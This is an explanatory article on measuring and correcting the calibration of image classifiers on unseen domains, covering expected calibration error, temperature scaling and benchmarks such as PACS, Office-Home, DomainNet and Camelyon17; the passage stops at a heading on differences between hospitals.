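# Image benchmarks for testing calibration on unseen domains: PACS, Office-Home, Camelyon17 and others

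## Calibration and how it is tested on an unseen domain

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, and for each picture it gives every class a probability. The probability of the class it picks is its confidence. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right: among 100 pictures that it classifies with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In the notation that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, perfect calibration means

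$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence.

Calibration matters whenever people use a model's confidence to decide what happens next. A laboratory might let software report every tissue slide on which its confidence exceeds 0.95 and pass the rest to a pathologist. If the software is right on only 80% of the slides it reports, nothing in the output shows that its confidence is too high.

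Calibration is easiest to achieve on images that resemble the training images, so a domain absent from training makes a harder test. A domain is a group of images that share an origin or style, such as sketches, or slides from one hospital. The classifier trains on labelled images from the source domains, and researchers measure its accuracy and calibration on the held-out target domain. Some experiments also use labelled images from calibration domains to adjust the classifier's confidence. PACS, for example, contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, so a researcher can train on three of these styles and test on the fourth.

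### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. Researchers usually show this with a reliability diagram. They sort the test images into bins by confidence (0.9 to 1.0, 0.8 to 0.9 and so on) and plot the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many images are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

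The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of test images, B_m is the set of images in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence in that bin. Take 1,000 target images that fall into three bins:

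| Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.140, or 14%. Over all 1,000 images, the mean confidence is 84% and the accuracy is 70%, also a difference of 14 points. The two figures match because every bin is overconfident. If one bin were underconfident, its gap would partly cancel the others in the overall averages but not in the ECE, which adds up absolute values.

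ECE has weaknesses, including its dependence on the choice of bins. A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. For example, one that assigned every image the same probabilities, equal to the overall class frequencies, would have an ECE close to zero.

### Logits, likelihood and temperature

The last layer of a neural network gives one unbounded score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling, the most common repair for poor calibration, divides all the logits by a single positive number T before the softmax:

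$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a network with three classes assigns an image the logits (3, 1, 0). At T = 1, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At T = 2, the logits become (1.5, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63, but the first class is still the most probable. The most probable class is the same for any T, so temperature scaling never changes accuracy. Temperatures above 1 soften the probabilities, and temperatures below 1 sharpen them.

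To choose T, researchers take labelled images that the network did not train on and look for the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In the example, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the loss from 0.17 to 0.46 if the first class is the true one, and reduces it from 2.17 to 1.46 if the second is. Softening therefore adds a little loss on each correct prediction and removes more on each wrong one, so the best temperature depends on how often the network is wrong. Temperature scaling is a form of post-hoc calibration, meaning it adjusts a trained classifier's outputs without retraining it.

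Networks often need softening because they train on the same loss, the NLL. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the NLL further only by raising its confidence, and Guo and colleagues observed that test accuracy can keep improving while the test NLL gets worse. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Corrections with many parameters generally did no better on their image datasets, and one of them raised that network's ECE to 25.49%. All these results rely on the paper's stated assumption that the images used to fit T and the test images come from the same distribution.

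### Why a temperature fitted on familiar images is often too low

Domain shift is any difference between the distribution of source images and that of target images. Much of the theory deals with a narrower case called covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(x), changes but the probability of each label given the image, P(y | x), stays the same. A move from photos to sketches roughly fits this case, because a sketch of a horse is still labelled "horse".

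Calibration can worsen on a new domain even when the labels keep their meaning, because it depends on all the images that receive a given confidence, and a new domain changes which images those are. For example, the photos that a network gives a confidence of 0.84 may be mostly easy ones, while the sketches given the same confidence may be ones it often gets wrong.

The best temperature can differ between the source and target domains. As a simplified example, a network might give the earlier logits, (3, 1, 0), to every picture. If the three classes are true with frequencies 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 on the source domains, T = 1 gives the lowest NLL. If the network errs more often on the target domain, where the frequencies are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, T = 2 gives the lowest NLL. With T fitted on source images, the network would still report 84% confidence on the target domain, where its predictions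 are right 63% of the time.

In practice, logits shrink somewhat on unfamiliar images, but usually not enough to keep the model calibrated. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on ordinary validation images, then tested on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the median ECE over the distorted test sets was 4.9% after temperature scaling, but for a quarter of them it was about 18% or more. The median without calibration was 12.7%, so temperature scaling helped but did not fully correct the miscalibration.

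In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) measured how far temperatures fitted on familiar data fall short on new data. They trained networks to recognise broad categories such as "dog" or "fungus" and tested them on subtypes absent from training. In their largest dataset, 25 categories of ImageNet photographs, one standard network's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, while its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Across their datasets, temperatures fitted on familiar subtypes were between 1.2 and 1.7, but new subtypes needed roughly 2 to 3. These higher temperatures reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on new subtypes to between 2% and 5% but raised it to about 10% on familiar ones, so no single temperature suited both.

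The size of the shortfall depends on the kind of shift. Su and colleagues distorted familiar pictures until accuracy had fallen as much as it did on new subtypes, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on average for the distorted pictures and by 9.9 for the new subtypes. PACS tests a change of style, which Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) studied directly in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*. Their network trained on photos, paintings and cartoons had an ECE of 14.62% on sketches before calibration, 14.21% with a temperature fitted on source images, and 4.07% with a temperature fitted on sketches. They also gave each test picture several altered styles inside the network and found that the pictures whose predictions varied most were the overconfident ones. Held-back source images presumably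 contain fewer such pictures, which would explain why a temperature fitted on them lowers confidence so little.

Temperatures fitted on source images can also fail completely. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of calibration in models for satellite images, one model's ECE under cloud cover stayed at about 40% after a temperature was fitted on clear images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that post-hoc calibration can make a network's calibration worse under severe shift. This can happen when a network is underconfident on source images, because the fitted temperature is then below 1 and sharpens the probabilities, while a harder domain needs softer ones.

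### Four levels of data access

How well a method can do depends heavily on the images it may use for calibration, so experiments make sense only in groups that share the same access. There are four levels, shown here with sketches as the target domain:

| Data access | Images available for calibration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled target images (oracle) | Target images with their labels | Labelled sketches |
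| Unlabelled target images | Labelled source images, plus target images without labels | Labelled photos and unlabelled sketches |
| Labelled images from extra domains | Labelled images from domains outside both training and test | Train on photos, calibrate on cartoons and paintings |
| Source domains only | Held-back images from the training domains | Train and calibrate on photos, cartoons and paintings |

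Oracle calibration fits the temperature with labelled target images. A real deployment lacks those labels (with enough of them, one could retrain the classifier), so the oracle serves as a reference. Source-only calibration, the natural starting point, fits the temperature on held-back images from the source domains. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tests both on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles. Source-only calibration, fitted there on a single source domain, raised the average ECE from 8.66% without calibration to 10.45%, while the oracle lowered it to 3.94%.

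A method can still have a lower ECE than the oracle, because the oracle minimises NLL, and the temperature with the lowest NLL need not have the lowest ECE. On PACS sketches, Choi and colleagues' method, which uses only source images, reached an ECE of 2.38%, compared with the oracle's 4.07%.

With unlabelled target images, researchers can exploit covariate shift. If P(y | x) is the same in both domains, the average loss on the target equals a weighted average of the loss on the source, where each source image has the weight

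$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}$$

If a kind of image makes up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, each source image of that kind gets a weight of five. Estimating the weights requires no target labels, only a second classifier trained to tell source images from target images. If a kind of image appears in the target but not in the source, the ratio of its target share to its source share has no finite value, and no weighting can make up for the missing evidence. Photos and sketches may overlap very little.

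Adding labelled domains can increase overlap with the target without using target data. Gong and colleagues show that the gap between the loss on the calibration domains and the loss on the target is at most half the sum of the variance of the weights (with the calibration domains in place of the source) and the mean squared calibration loss. With several varied domains, one is more likely to resemble the target, which lowers the variance. This result is an upper limit, so it supports adding domains but doesn't predict how much that will help on a given dataset.

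Researchers disagree about which kind of access is realistic. Gong and colleagues consider it more reasonable to ask for several labelled domains than for target images, for example when a car must drive in weather that nobody has recorded. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) discuss a related method that predicts a temperature from several domains. They call its requirements highly impractical because the available domains must also capture the shifts that occur later. Both objections are reasonable, and which kind of access is realistic depends on the application. A hospital network may well hold labelled slides from several sites, while the maker of a new sensor may have none.

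Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that is not in the table. They added a small number of images unrelated to the task, photographs of textures, to the images used for calibration. Across eight classification tasks, this was the most effective strategy they found for calibrating single networks under shift. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, as it did with the temperatures for new subtypes.

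### Leave-one-domain-out

A result on only one target domain could be luck, so leave-one-domain-out testing uses each domain as the target in turn. Researchers train on all the other domains and test on the target. PACS has four domains, so this takes four runs. In the first, they might train on paintings, cartoons and photos and test on sketches. In the second, they might train on paintings, cartoons and sketches and test on photos.

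Choi and colleagues divided the images of the three source domains into a training part and a validation part. They trained a network on the first, fitted the temperature on the second and computed the ECE on the fourth domain. With this source-only calibration, the ECE was 9.70% on paintings, 11.30% on cartoons, 1.01% on photos and 14.21% on sketches, an average of 9.06%. Each figure comes from a different network, because the training domains change from run to run, so the difference between photos and sketches reflects both the target domain and the domains the network was trained on.

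The networks in these runs had already trained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs, before training on PACS. Photos were therefore unseen only in the second stage of training, and the earlier exposure probably accounts for much of the 1.01%.

Experiments that use extra domains for calibration have to divide the domains differently. On Office-Home, Gong and colleagues train on one domain, calibrate on two and test on the last, which gives 12 combinations of source and target. This division weakens the classifier. When Choi and colleagues tried it on PACS, average accuracy on the target fell from 77.95% to 50.20%, because two of the three domains available for training were used for calibration instead.

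## PACS, Office-Home and the other object and digit datasets

Researchers built these datasets to study accuracy in domain generalisation or domain adaptation. In domain generalisation, a classifier trains on several source domains so that it also works on a domain it has never seen. In domain adaptation, it may also learn from unlabelled target images. Calibration researchers later adopted the datasets with their existing class lists, domain sizes and splits, which affect what a calibration score means.

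| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains and images in each | Usual split | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (2017) | 9,991 | 7 | Photo 1,670; art painting 2,048; cartoon 2,344; sketch 3,929 | 90% training, 10% validation | Drawing style |
| Office-Home (2017) | About 15,500 | 65 | Art, clipart, product, real-world; about 3,900 each on average | 90% training, 10% validation | Style, background, viewpoint |
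| VLCS (2013) | 10,729 | 5 | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007; about 2,700 each on average | 30% for testing; the rest 90% training, 10% validation | Camera, lighting, viewpoint, choice of pictures |
| DomainNet (2018) | About 586,000 | 345 | Clipart and infograph about 52,000 each; painting and sketch about 76,000 each; real about 176,000; quickdraw 172,500 | 80% training, 20% validation | Style and medium |
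| Digits-DG (2020) | 24,000 | 10 | MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN, SYN; 6,000 each | 80% training, 20% validation | Font, background, colour |

### PACS: seven classes in four styles

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, introduced PACS because they thought the existing benchmarks were too easy and didn't reflect a real need. The domains in those benchmarks were all photographs, which differed in camera type or collection method. Someone who needs a classifier for a new kind of photograph can usually find enough examples to train one. But sketches, or paintings in a particular style, may be scarce, so it is useful to train a classifier on photographs and apply it to sketches.

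PACS uses the seven classes that Caltech256 (photos), Sketchy (photos and sketches), TU-Berlin (sketches) and Google Images (paintings, cartoons and photos) have in common. The classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person.

The PACS domains differ in size. *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists 3,929 sketches but only 1,670 photos. A network therefore has 6,062 source images when sketches are the target and 8,321 when photos are. Sketches may be a hard target partly because holding them out removes the most data, not only because of their style.

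Li and colleagues use nine tenths of each source domain for training and one tenth for validation, then test on the whole held-out domain. Later work often keeps this split, including *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2022). When sketches are the target, source-only calibration has about 600 validation images, which is enough to fit a single temperature but not much for a correction with many parameters.

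PACS tests whether a network stays calibrated when colour and texture disappear. A sketch of a giraffe, for example, keeps the animal's outline but loses its coat's colour and pattern. A network that relied on the coat will make more mistakes, and it stays calibrated only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

### Measuring the shift in PACS

Li and colleagues measured the distance between domains in two ways, and compared PACS with VLCS each time. They began with the features that a trained network computes for each image in one of its last layers. For each domain, they averaged these features over all images and applied a softmax, which gave a list of positive numbers that sum to one. They then compared the lists using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two such lists P and Q is

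$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{k} P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only three features and the source domain has the list (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its divergence from a target with (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is 0.025, and from a target with (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) it is 0.36. The overall shift is an average over all pairs of source and target domains:

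$$D_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(D_i^{s}\,\|\,D_j^{t}\bigr)$$

Here n is the number of source domains, m is the number of target domains, and the weight λᵢ corrects for differences in source domain size. In leave-one-domain-out testing on PACS, n is 3 and m is 1. The shift, averaged over the choice of target, was clearly larger for PACS than for VLCS. In a two-dimensional map of the features, PACS images also formed separate groups by domain, while VLCS images were mostly mixed together.

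This measure is crude because it reduces each domain to its average features. Two domains with the same average would have zero divergence even if one contained much more varied images.

Li and colleagues also measured how much accuracy fell when a network was trained on the other domains instead of the one it was tested on. The average drop was 20.2 percentage points for PACS and 10.0 for VLCS. They treat accuracy within a domain as an upper limit, so the drop indicates how much a better method could gain.

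The drop in accuracy also directly affects calibration, because the ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy. If a network is calibrated within a domain and its accuracy drops by 20.2 points on a new one while its confidence stays the same, its ECE on the new domain will be at least 20.2%. In practice, confidence also falls somewhat on unfamiliar images, which reduces the gap.

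Li and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image network, and accuracy drops less with newer networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained a larger network, ResNet-50, and reached an average accuracy of 85.7% on unseen PACS domains. Even if its accuracy on the training domains were perfect, the drop would be only 14.3 points.

### Why photos are the easy target in PACS

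Networks tested on PACS are usually pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so they don't have to learn what photos look like. Fine-tuning on paintings, cartoons and sketches only adapts their features to the seven classes.

Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained only a linear classifier on the three source domains, leaving the pre-trained features unchanged. It correctly classified 82.83% of photos, compared with 55.39% of paintings, 52.86% of cartoons and 43.89% of sketches. Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy by about 10 points on sketches and about 5 on photos. They also say that photos are the least useful target because they are already plentiful.

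Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) provide further evidence in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*. They repainted source images in the style of other source images, so the network saw each object in many styles. With a ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, accuracy on sketches rose from 67.01% to 81.61%, while accuracy on photos fell slightly, from 95.83% to 94.95%. Varied styles help when the target style is new, but these networks have already seen photos in ImageNet. PACS photos may also be inherently easy to classify. Separating the two explanations would require training a network on PACS without ImageNet.

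Overconfidence is hard to detect from ECE when a model is nearly always right on the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ResNet-50 classified 97.8% of photos correctly, so its ECE would have been only 2.2% even if it had given every photo a confidence of 100%. A low ECE on photos is therefore weak evidence that a calibration method works, and including it lowers the average over the four targets. In Choi and colleagues' source-only results, the average ECE is 9.06% with photos and 11.74% without them, so it helps to see the four figures separately.

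### Office-Home: many classes with few images each

Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues built Office-Home at Arizona State University because the standard domain adaptation datasets were too small for deep learning (*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2017). The Office dataset, popular at the time, had 4,110 images in 31 classes. Office-Home has nearly four times as many images and about twice as many classes, all everyday objects.

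Office-Home's four domains are art, clipart, product images and real-world images. Art includes sketches, paintings and ornaments, and the real-world images are ordinary camera photographs. Venkateswara and colleagues downloaded public-domain pictures for these two domains from sites such as Flickr and DeviantArt. They took the clipart from several clipart websites and the product images, which show objects without a background, from Amazon. They then filtered the pictures by hand for quality, size and content. The remaining images range from clipart of 18 × 18 pixels to photographs of 6500 × 4900 pixels.

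Office-Home has few images per class. Venkateswara and colleagues report an average of around 70 and a maximum of 99, evidently within one domain, although dividing the total by 65 classes and four domains gives about 60. The smallest class has 15 images in art, 23 in real-world, 38 in product and 39 in clipart. With the usual 90/10 split, the three source domains together provide about 18 validation images per class. One can fit a single temperature to all the validation images, but a separate correction for each class would rely on very little data.

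The large number of classes also affects confidence. For example, pens, pencils and markers are separate classes, and a drawing may not show clearly which one it is. A calibrated network should then divide its probability among the plausible classes. This is hard to learn from about 50 training images per class and domain, because a network can memorise so few images and keep raising its confidence, as described in the previous section.

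Many errors on Office-Home are not caused by domain shift. Venkateswara and colleagues trained and tested a linear classifier within each domain, using features from a pre-trained network, and it correctly classified 44.99% of images in art, 53.95% in clipart, 59.70% in real-world and 66.41% in product. A temperature fitted on source images can already account for this kind of difficulty, so only the additional errors on the target domain require further correction.

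Accuracy also depends on which domains are used for training and testing. Venkateswara and colleagues tested their method on all 12 pairs of source and target domains in Office-Home, letting it learn from unlabelled target images. Accuracy was lowest (29.91%) with product images as the source and art as the target, and highest (62.54%) with real-world images as the source and product images as the target. Calibration experiments that train on a single domain, such as those of Gong and colleagues, average over pairs that vary similarly in difficulty.

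### VLCS: photographs that people collected differently

VLCS is older than PACS and contains only photographs. Its initials stand for the four collections it combines, VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. The five classes are bird, car, chair, dog and person. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the dataset to Fang, Xu and Rockmore, who in 2013 published a method for learning from several biased collections. Li and colleagues trace the idea to Torralba and Efros, whose 2011 study showed that popular image datasets differ systematically and that classifiers trained on one often do poorly on another.

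Cappio Borlino and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to camera type, lighting and viewpoint. They also note that Caltech101 pictures centre on one object, whereas the other three collections show whole scenes. Accuracy varies accordingly, with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's network classifying 97.6% of Caltech101 images correctly but only 63.3% of LabelMe images, although both sets are photographs.

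Researchers can use VLCS to study calibration under collection bias, the differences that come from how people chose and labelled the pictures. This bias can change the labels as well as the images. For example, if a street scene contains both a car and a person but has only one label, that label may depend on who collected the picture. P(y | x) then differs between domains, and the covariate shift assumption doesn't hold.

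The share of each class also seems to differ. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to pick out one class at a time and reported average precision, which for a random ranking roughly equals the class's share of the images. On SUN09, the two classifiers they compared scored over 70% for cars, but only 1.12% and 1.89% for dogs and 0.59% and 2.01% for birds. Scores this low suggest that SUN09 contains hardly any dogs or birds.

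Such differences can make a network underconfident. Suppose half the blurry animals in the source domains are dogs and half are birds, so the network learns to give each class a probability of 0.5 when it sees one. In a target domain that contains birds but almost no dogs, a blurry animal is nearly always a bird. If the network predicts "bird" with a confidence of 0.5, it will be right almost every time. Raising the temperature, the usual remedy on a new domain, would make the underconfidence worse by lowering the network's confidence further.

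For VLCS, researchers commonly test on a fixed 30% of the images instead of the usual whole target domain. Cappio Borlino and colleagues divide the rest into 90% for training and 10% for validation. The test sets average roughly 800 images per target. If these fell evenly into ten confidence bins, each bin would hold 80 images, and its measured accuracy would typically be off by about 5 points by chance. Small differences in ECE between methods on VLCS therefore mean little unless they recur over several runs.

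### DomainNet: 345 classes and very low accuracy

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) created DomainNet in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* because smaller datasets left little room to show progress. Accuracy was already around 90% on Office and 99% on a collection of five digit datasets. DomainNet was by far the largest domain adaptation dataset at the time.

The images in five of DomainNet's domains (clipart, infographics, paintings, real photographs and sketches) come from image search engines. Peng and colleagues searched for the name of a class together with the name of a domain, such as "aeroplane painting". The sixth domain, quickdraw, contains drawings by players of the online game Quick, Draw!. They took 500 drawings for each class and, because the game stores each drawing as a series of points, joined the points with smooth curves.

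Peng and colleagues list 569,010 images for DomainNet in their comparison of datasets, but the counts in their text add up to about 596,000. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count 586,575 in the version they use. By any of these counts, even the smallest domain contains tens of thousands of images, so chance affects the overall ECE much less than on PACS or VLCS.

DomainNet tests calibration on some domains where a network is wrong on most images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's network was right on 60.6% of real photographs, but on only 19.2% of infographics and 12.8% of quickdraw drawings. A network with that quickdraw accuracy would need a mean confidence of about 13% to be calibrated there. If its mean confidence were 50%, its ECE would be at least 37%. An average over the six domains can depend heavily on infographics and quickdraw, just as photos pull the PACS average down.

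### Digits-DG: a controlled test on small images

Zhou and colleagues built Digits-DG by randomly drawing 600 images per class from each of four existing digit datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and MNIST-M contains MNIST digits blended with random patches of colour. SVHN contains house numbers photographed in the street, and SYN contains computer-generated digits with varied fonts, backgrounds and colours. Zhou and colleagues train on 80% of the images in the source domains, keep the other 20% for validation and test on all images in the target domain.

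Digits-DG comes closer to pure covariate shift than the object datasets do. Each class has the same number of images in every domain, so the class shares don't change as they seem to in VLCS, and a digit's label is the same in any font.

Digits-DG also avoids most of the problem with ImageNet, because the usual network is built and trained for the digits instead of starting from a large network that has already seen photographs. *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes this network, which has only four convolutional layers. With ordinary training on the three source domains, Zhou and colleagues measured an accuracy of 95.8% on MNIST, 78.6% on SYN, 61.7% on SVHN and 58.8% on MNIST-M. Recognizing digits is still very different from the object recognition that most calibration studies focus on, so a method that works on digits needs further tests on larger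 images.

### Wrong labels and repeated images

Wrong labels matter in calibration work because they make confident, correct predictions count as confident mistakes. If 1% of the photos in PACS had wrong labels, a network that recognised every photo correctly with 100% confidence would have a measured ECE of 1%, about as high as Choi and colleagues' source-only result on photos. The same rate of wrong labels would matter much less on sketches, where they reported a far higher ECE.

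Image searches are unreliable, as Peng and colleagues found when they built DomainNet. They collected 1.2 million images and hired 20 people to remove the unsuitable ones, which took about 2,500 hours. Two people checked each image, and the dataset kept only the images both accepted, about 423,500 or 35%. PACS also contains images from Google, but Li and colleagues don't describe how they checked them. DomainNet's quickdraw images came directly from the Quick, Draw! game, where a player's attempt at an aeroplane may look like something else.

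Images repeated across domains cause a different problem, because they make the target domain more familiar than it should be. In Rotated MNIST, each domain contains digits turned by a different angle. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits for every domain, so networks are tested on digits they have already seen at another angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data into training, so they gave each domain its own digits.

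Digits-DG may have a milder form of the same problem, since MNIST-M consists of altered MNIST digits. If both domains' samples of 600 per class were drawn independently from MNIST's 70,000 images (about 7,000 per class), about 9% of the digits in one domain will also appear in the other. PACS could also contain related pictures. Researchers use Sketchy, one of its sources, to match sketches with individual photos, so a photo and a sketch of it may have ended up in different domains.

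### DomainBed and the move to calibration

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, splits and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then at Facebook AI Research, wrote DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. The software downloads the datasets, trains the networks and produces the tables of results. The first version covered nine training methods and seven datasets: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet, Rotated MNIST, Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, but not Digits-DG. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals from camera traps at four locations.

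DomainBed pools all the images in a domain and randomly splits them 80/20, discarding the original splits. It uses the larger part for training, or for testing if the domain is the target, and the smaller part for choosing settings such as the learning rate. It tries each method with 20 random combinations of settings per target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new splits, which required training 45,900 networks.

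The main result was that empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training on the pooled source images, did about as well as any specialised method. Its average accuracy over the seven datasets was 67.0%, and the best method reached 67.2%. The accuracies of ERM on the four object datasets show how unequal the targets are:

| Dataset | Accuracy of ERM by target domain (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
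| PACS | Photo 97.8; art painting 88.1; sketch 79.1; cartoon 77.9 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | Caltech101 97.6; VOC2007 76.4; SUN09 72.2; LabelMe 63.3 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | Real-world 77.3; product 76.5; art 62.7; clipart 53.4 | 67.5 |
| DomainNet | Real 60.6; clipart 58.4; sketch 49.7; painting 46.3; infograph 19.2; quickdraw 12.8 | 41.2 |

These figures depend on how one chooses the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose them. On PACS, ERM reached 85.7% when they picked the network with the highest accuracy on validation images from the source domains, 83.3% when they left out each source domain in turn, and 87.1% when they used labelled images from the target. They call the third "oracle" selection and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. It differs from oracle calibration, which uses target labels only to adjust the confidence of a finished network. If a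 calibration study combined source-only calibration with oracle selection, its networks would still have benefited from target labels.

The shared software hasn't made every result repeatable. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), which tests a new training method in DomainBed, reports that the published code and random seeds produce different settings from those behind the published results.

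The same datasets suited calibration research because their domains and class labels were ready, leave-one-domain-out testing was already the custom, and published accuracies made it easy to see whether a network had trained properly. The test run used to measure a network's accuracy also produces the probabilities needed to measure its calibration. Gong and colleagues used Office-Home to study calibration, and Choi and colleagues used PACS.

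Some of the DomainBed datasets are less suitable for testing calibration. In Colored MNIST, which has two classes, a digit's colour is correlated with its label, but the correlation reverses in one of the domains. With that domain as the target, ERM's accuracy was only 10.0%. Confidence can't fall below 50% when there are two classes, so even an infinite temperature would leave an ECE of 40%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expect the relation between images and labels to stay the same in the other six datasets, although the scenes in VLCS give some reason for doubt.

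They also question whether datasets of drawings represent a realistic problem, arguing that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect and label a few and train on those. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving scenes from different cities as more useful alternatives. Calibration studies have also used medical images. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five hospitals, and on artificially distorted photographs.

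## Camelyon17 and other datasets whose domains are hospitals, laboratories or regions

Each hospital prepares and scans slides in its own way, so slides from a new hospital will differ from those a classifier was trained on. These differences arise from ordinary practice, whereas researchers chose the styles that separate the domains in PACS and Office-Home. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. They consider datasets such as PACS useful for controlled studies, but note that a network can be robust to one kind of shift and not to another.

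Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if models trained in the ordinary way performed clearly worse under the shift than without it. They left out several real shifts that barely reduced performance, so results on WILDS probably overstate the effect of a typical change of hospital or region.

Three of the ten datasets recur in calibration research. Camelyon17 contains tissue from five hospitals, FMoW contains satellite images from different years and regions, and RxRx1 contains cell images from different laboratory batches. Koh and colleagues split them as follows:

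| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Validation images from new domains | Test images from new domains | Held-back images from the training domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 302,436 (three hospitals) | 34,904 (fourth hospital) | 85,054 (fifth hospital) | 33,560 |
| FMoW | 62 | 76,863 (2002–2013) | 19,915 (2013–2016) | 22,108 (2016–2018) | 22,810 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 | 40,612 (33 batches) | 9,854 (4 batches) | 34,432 (14 batches) | 40,612 |

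### Camelyon17: from slide to label

Breast cancer often spreads to the lymph nodes first. To check for this, a laboratory cuts a thin section from a node, stains it and scans it under a microscope, which gives a very large picture called a whole-slide image. The original CAMELYON17 challenge provided 1,000 of these images from five hospitals in the Netherlands. Participants had to determine how far the cancer had spread in each patient's lymph nodes. The training and test sets both contained slides from all five hospitals, so the challenge didn't test how well a method would work at a new hospital.

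Pathologists had outlined the tumours on only 50 of the slides, ten from each hospital. Koh and colleagues turned these 50 slides into small labelled pictures in four steps:

1. They took a reduced copy of each slide, with a quarter of the full resolution in each direction. One pixel then covers about a thousandth of a millimetre.
2. They cut the slide into patches of 96 × 96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time. Neighbouring patches overlap, but their central squares of 32 × 32 pixels don't.
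3. They labelled a patch "tumour" if at least one pixel of its central square lay in a tumour, and "normal" if the square contained no tumour and at least 20% normal tissue. They discarded the remaining patches, which were mostly background.
4. They kept nearly all the tumour patches and drew normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both in each split.

This produced 455,954 patches. A network receives the whole patch as input, but the label depends only on the central ninth of its area. At the edge of a tumour, a single pixel can determine the label, and a pathologist's outline is unlikely to be accurate to the pixel. A calibrated network should therefore have low confidence on many of these patches, even when they come from a hospital in its training data.

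### What differs between the hospitals

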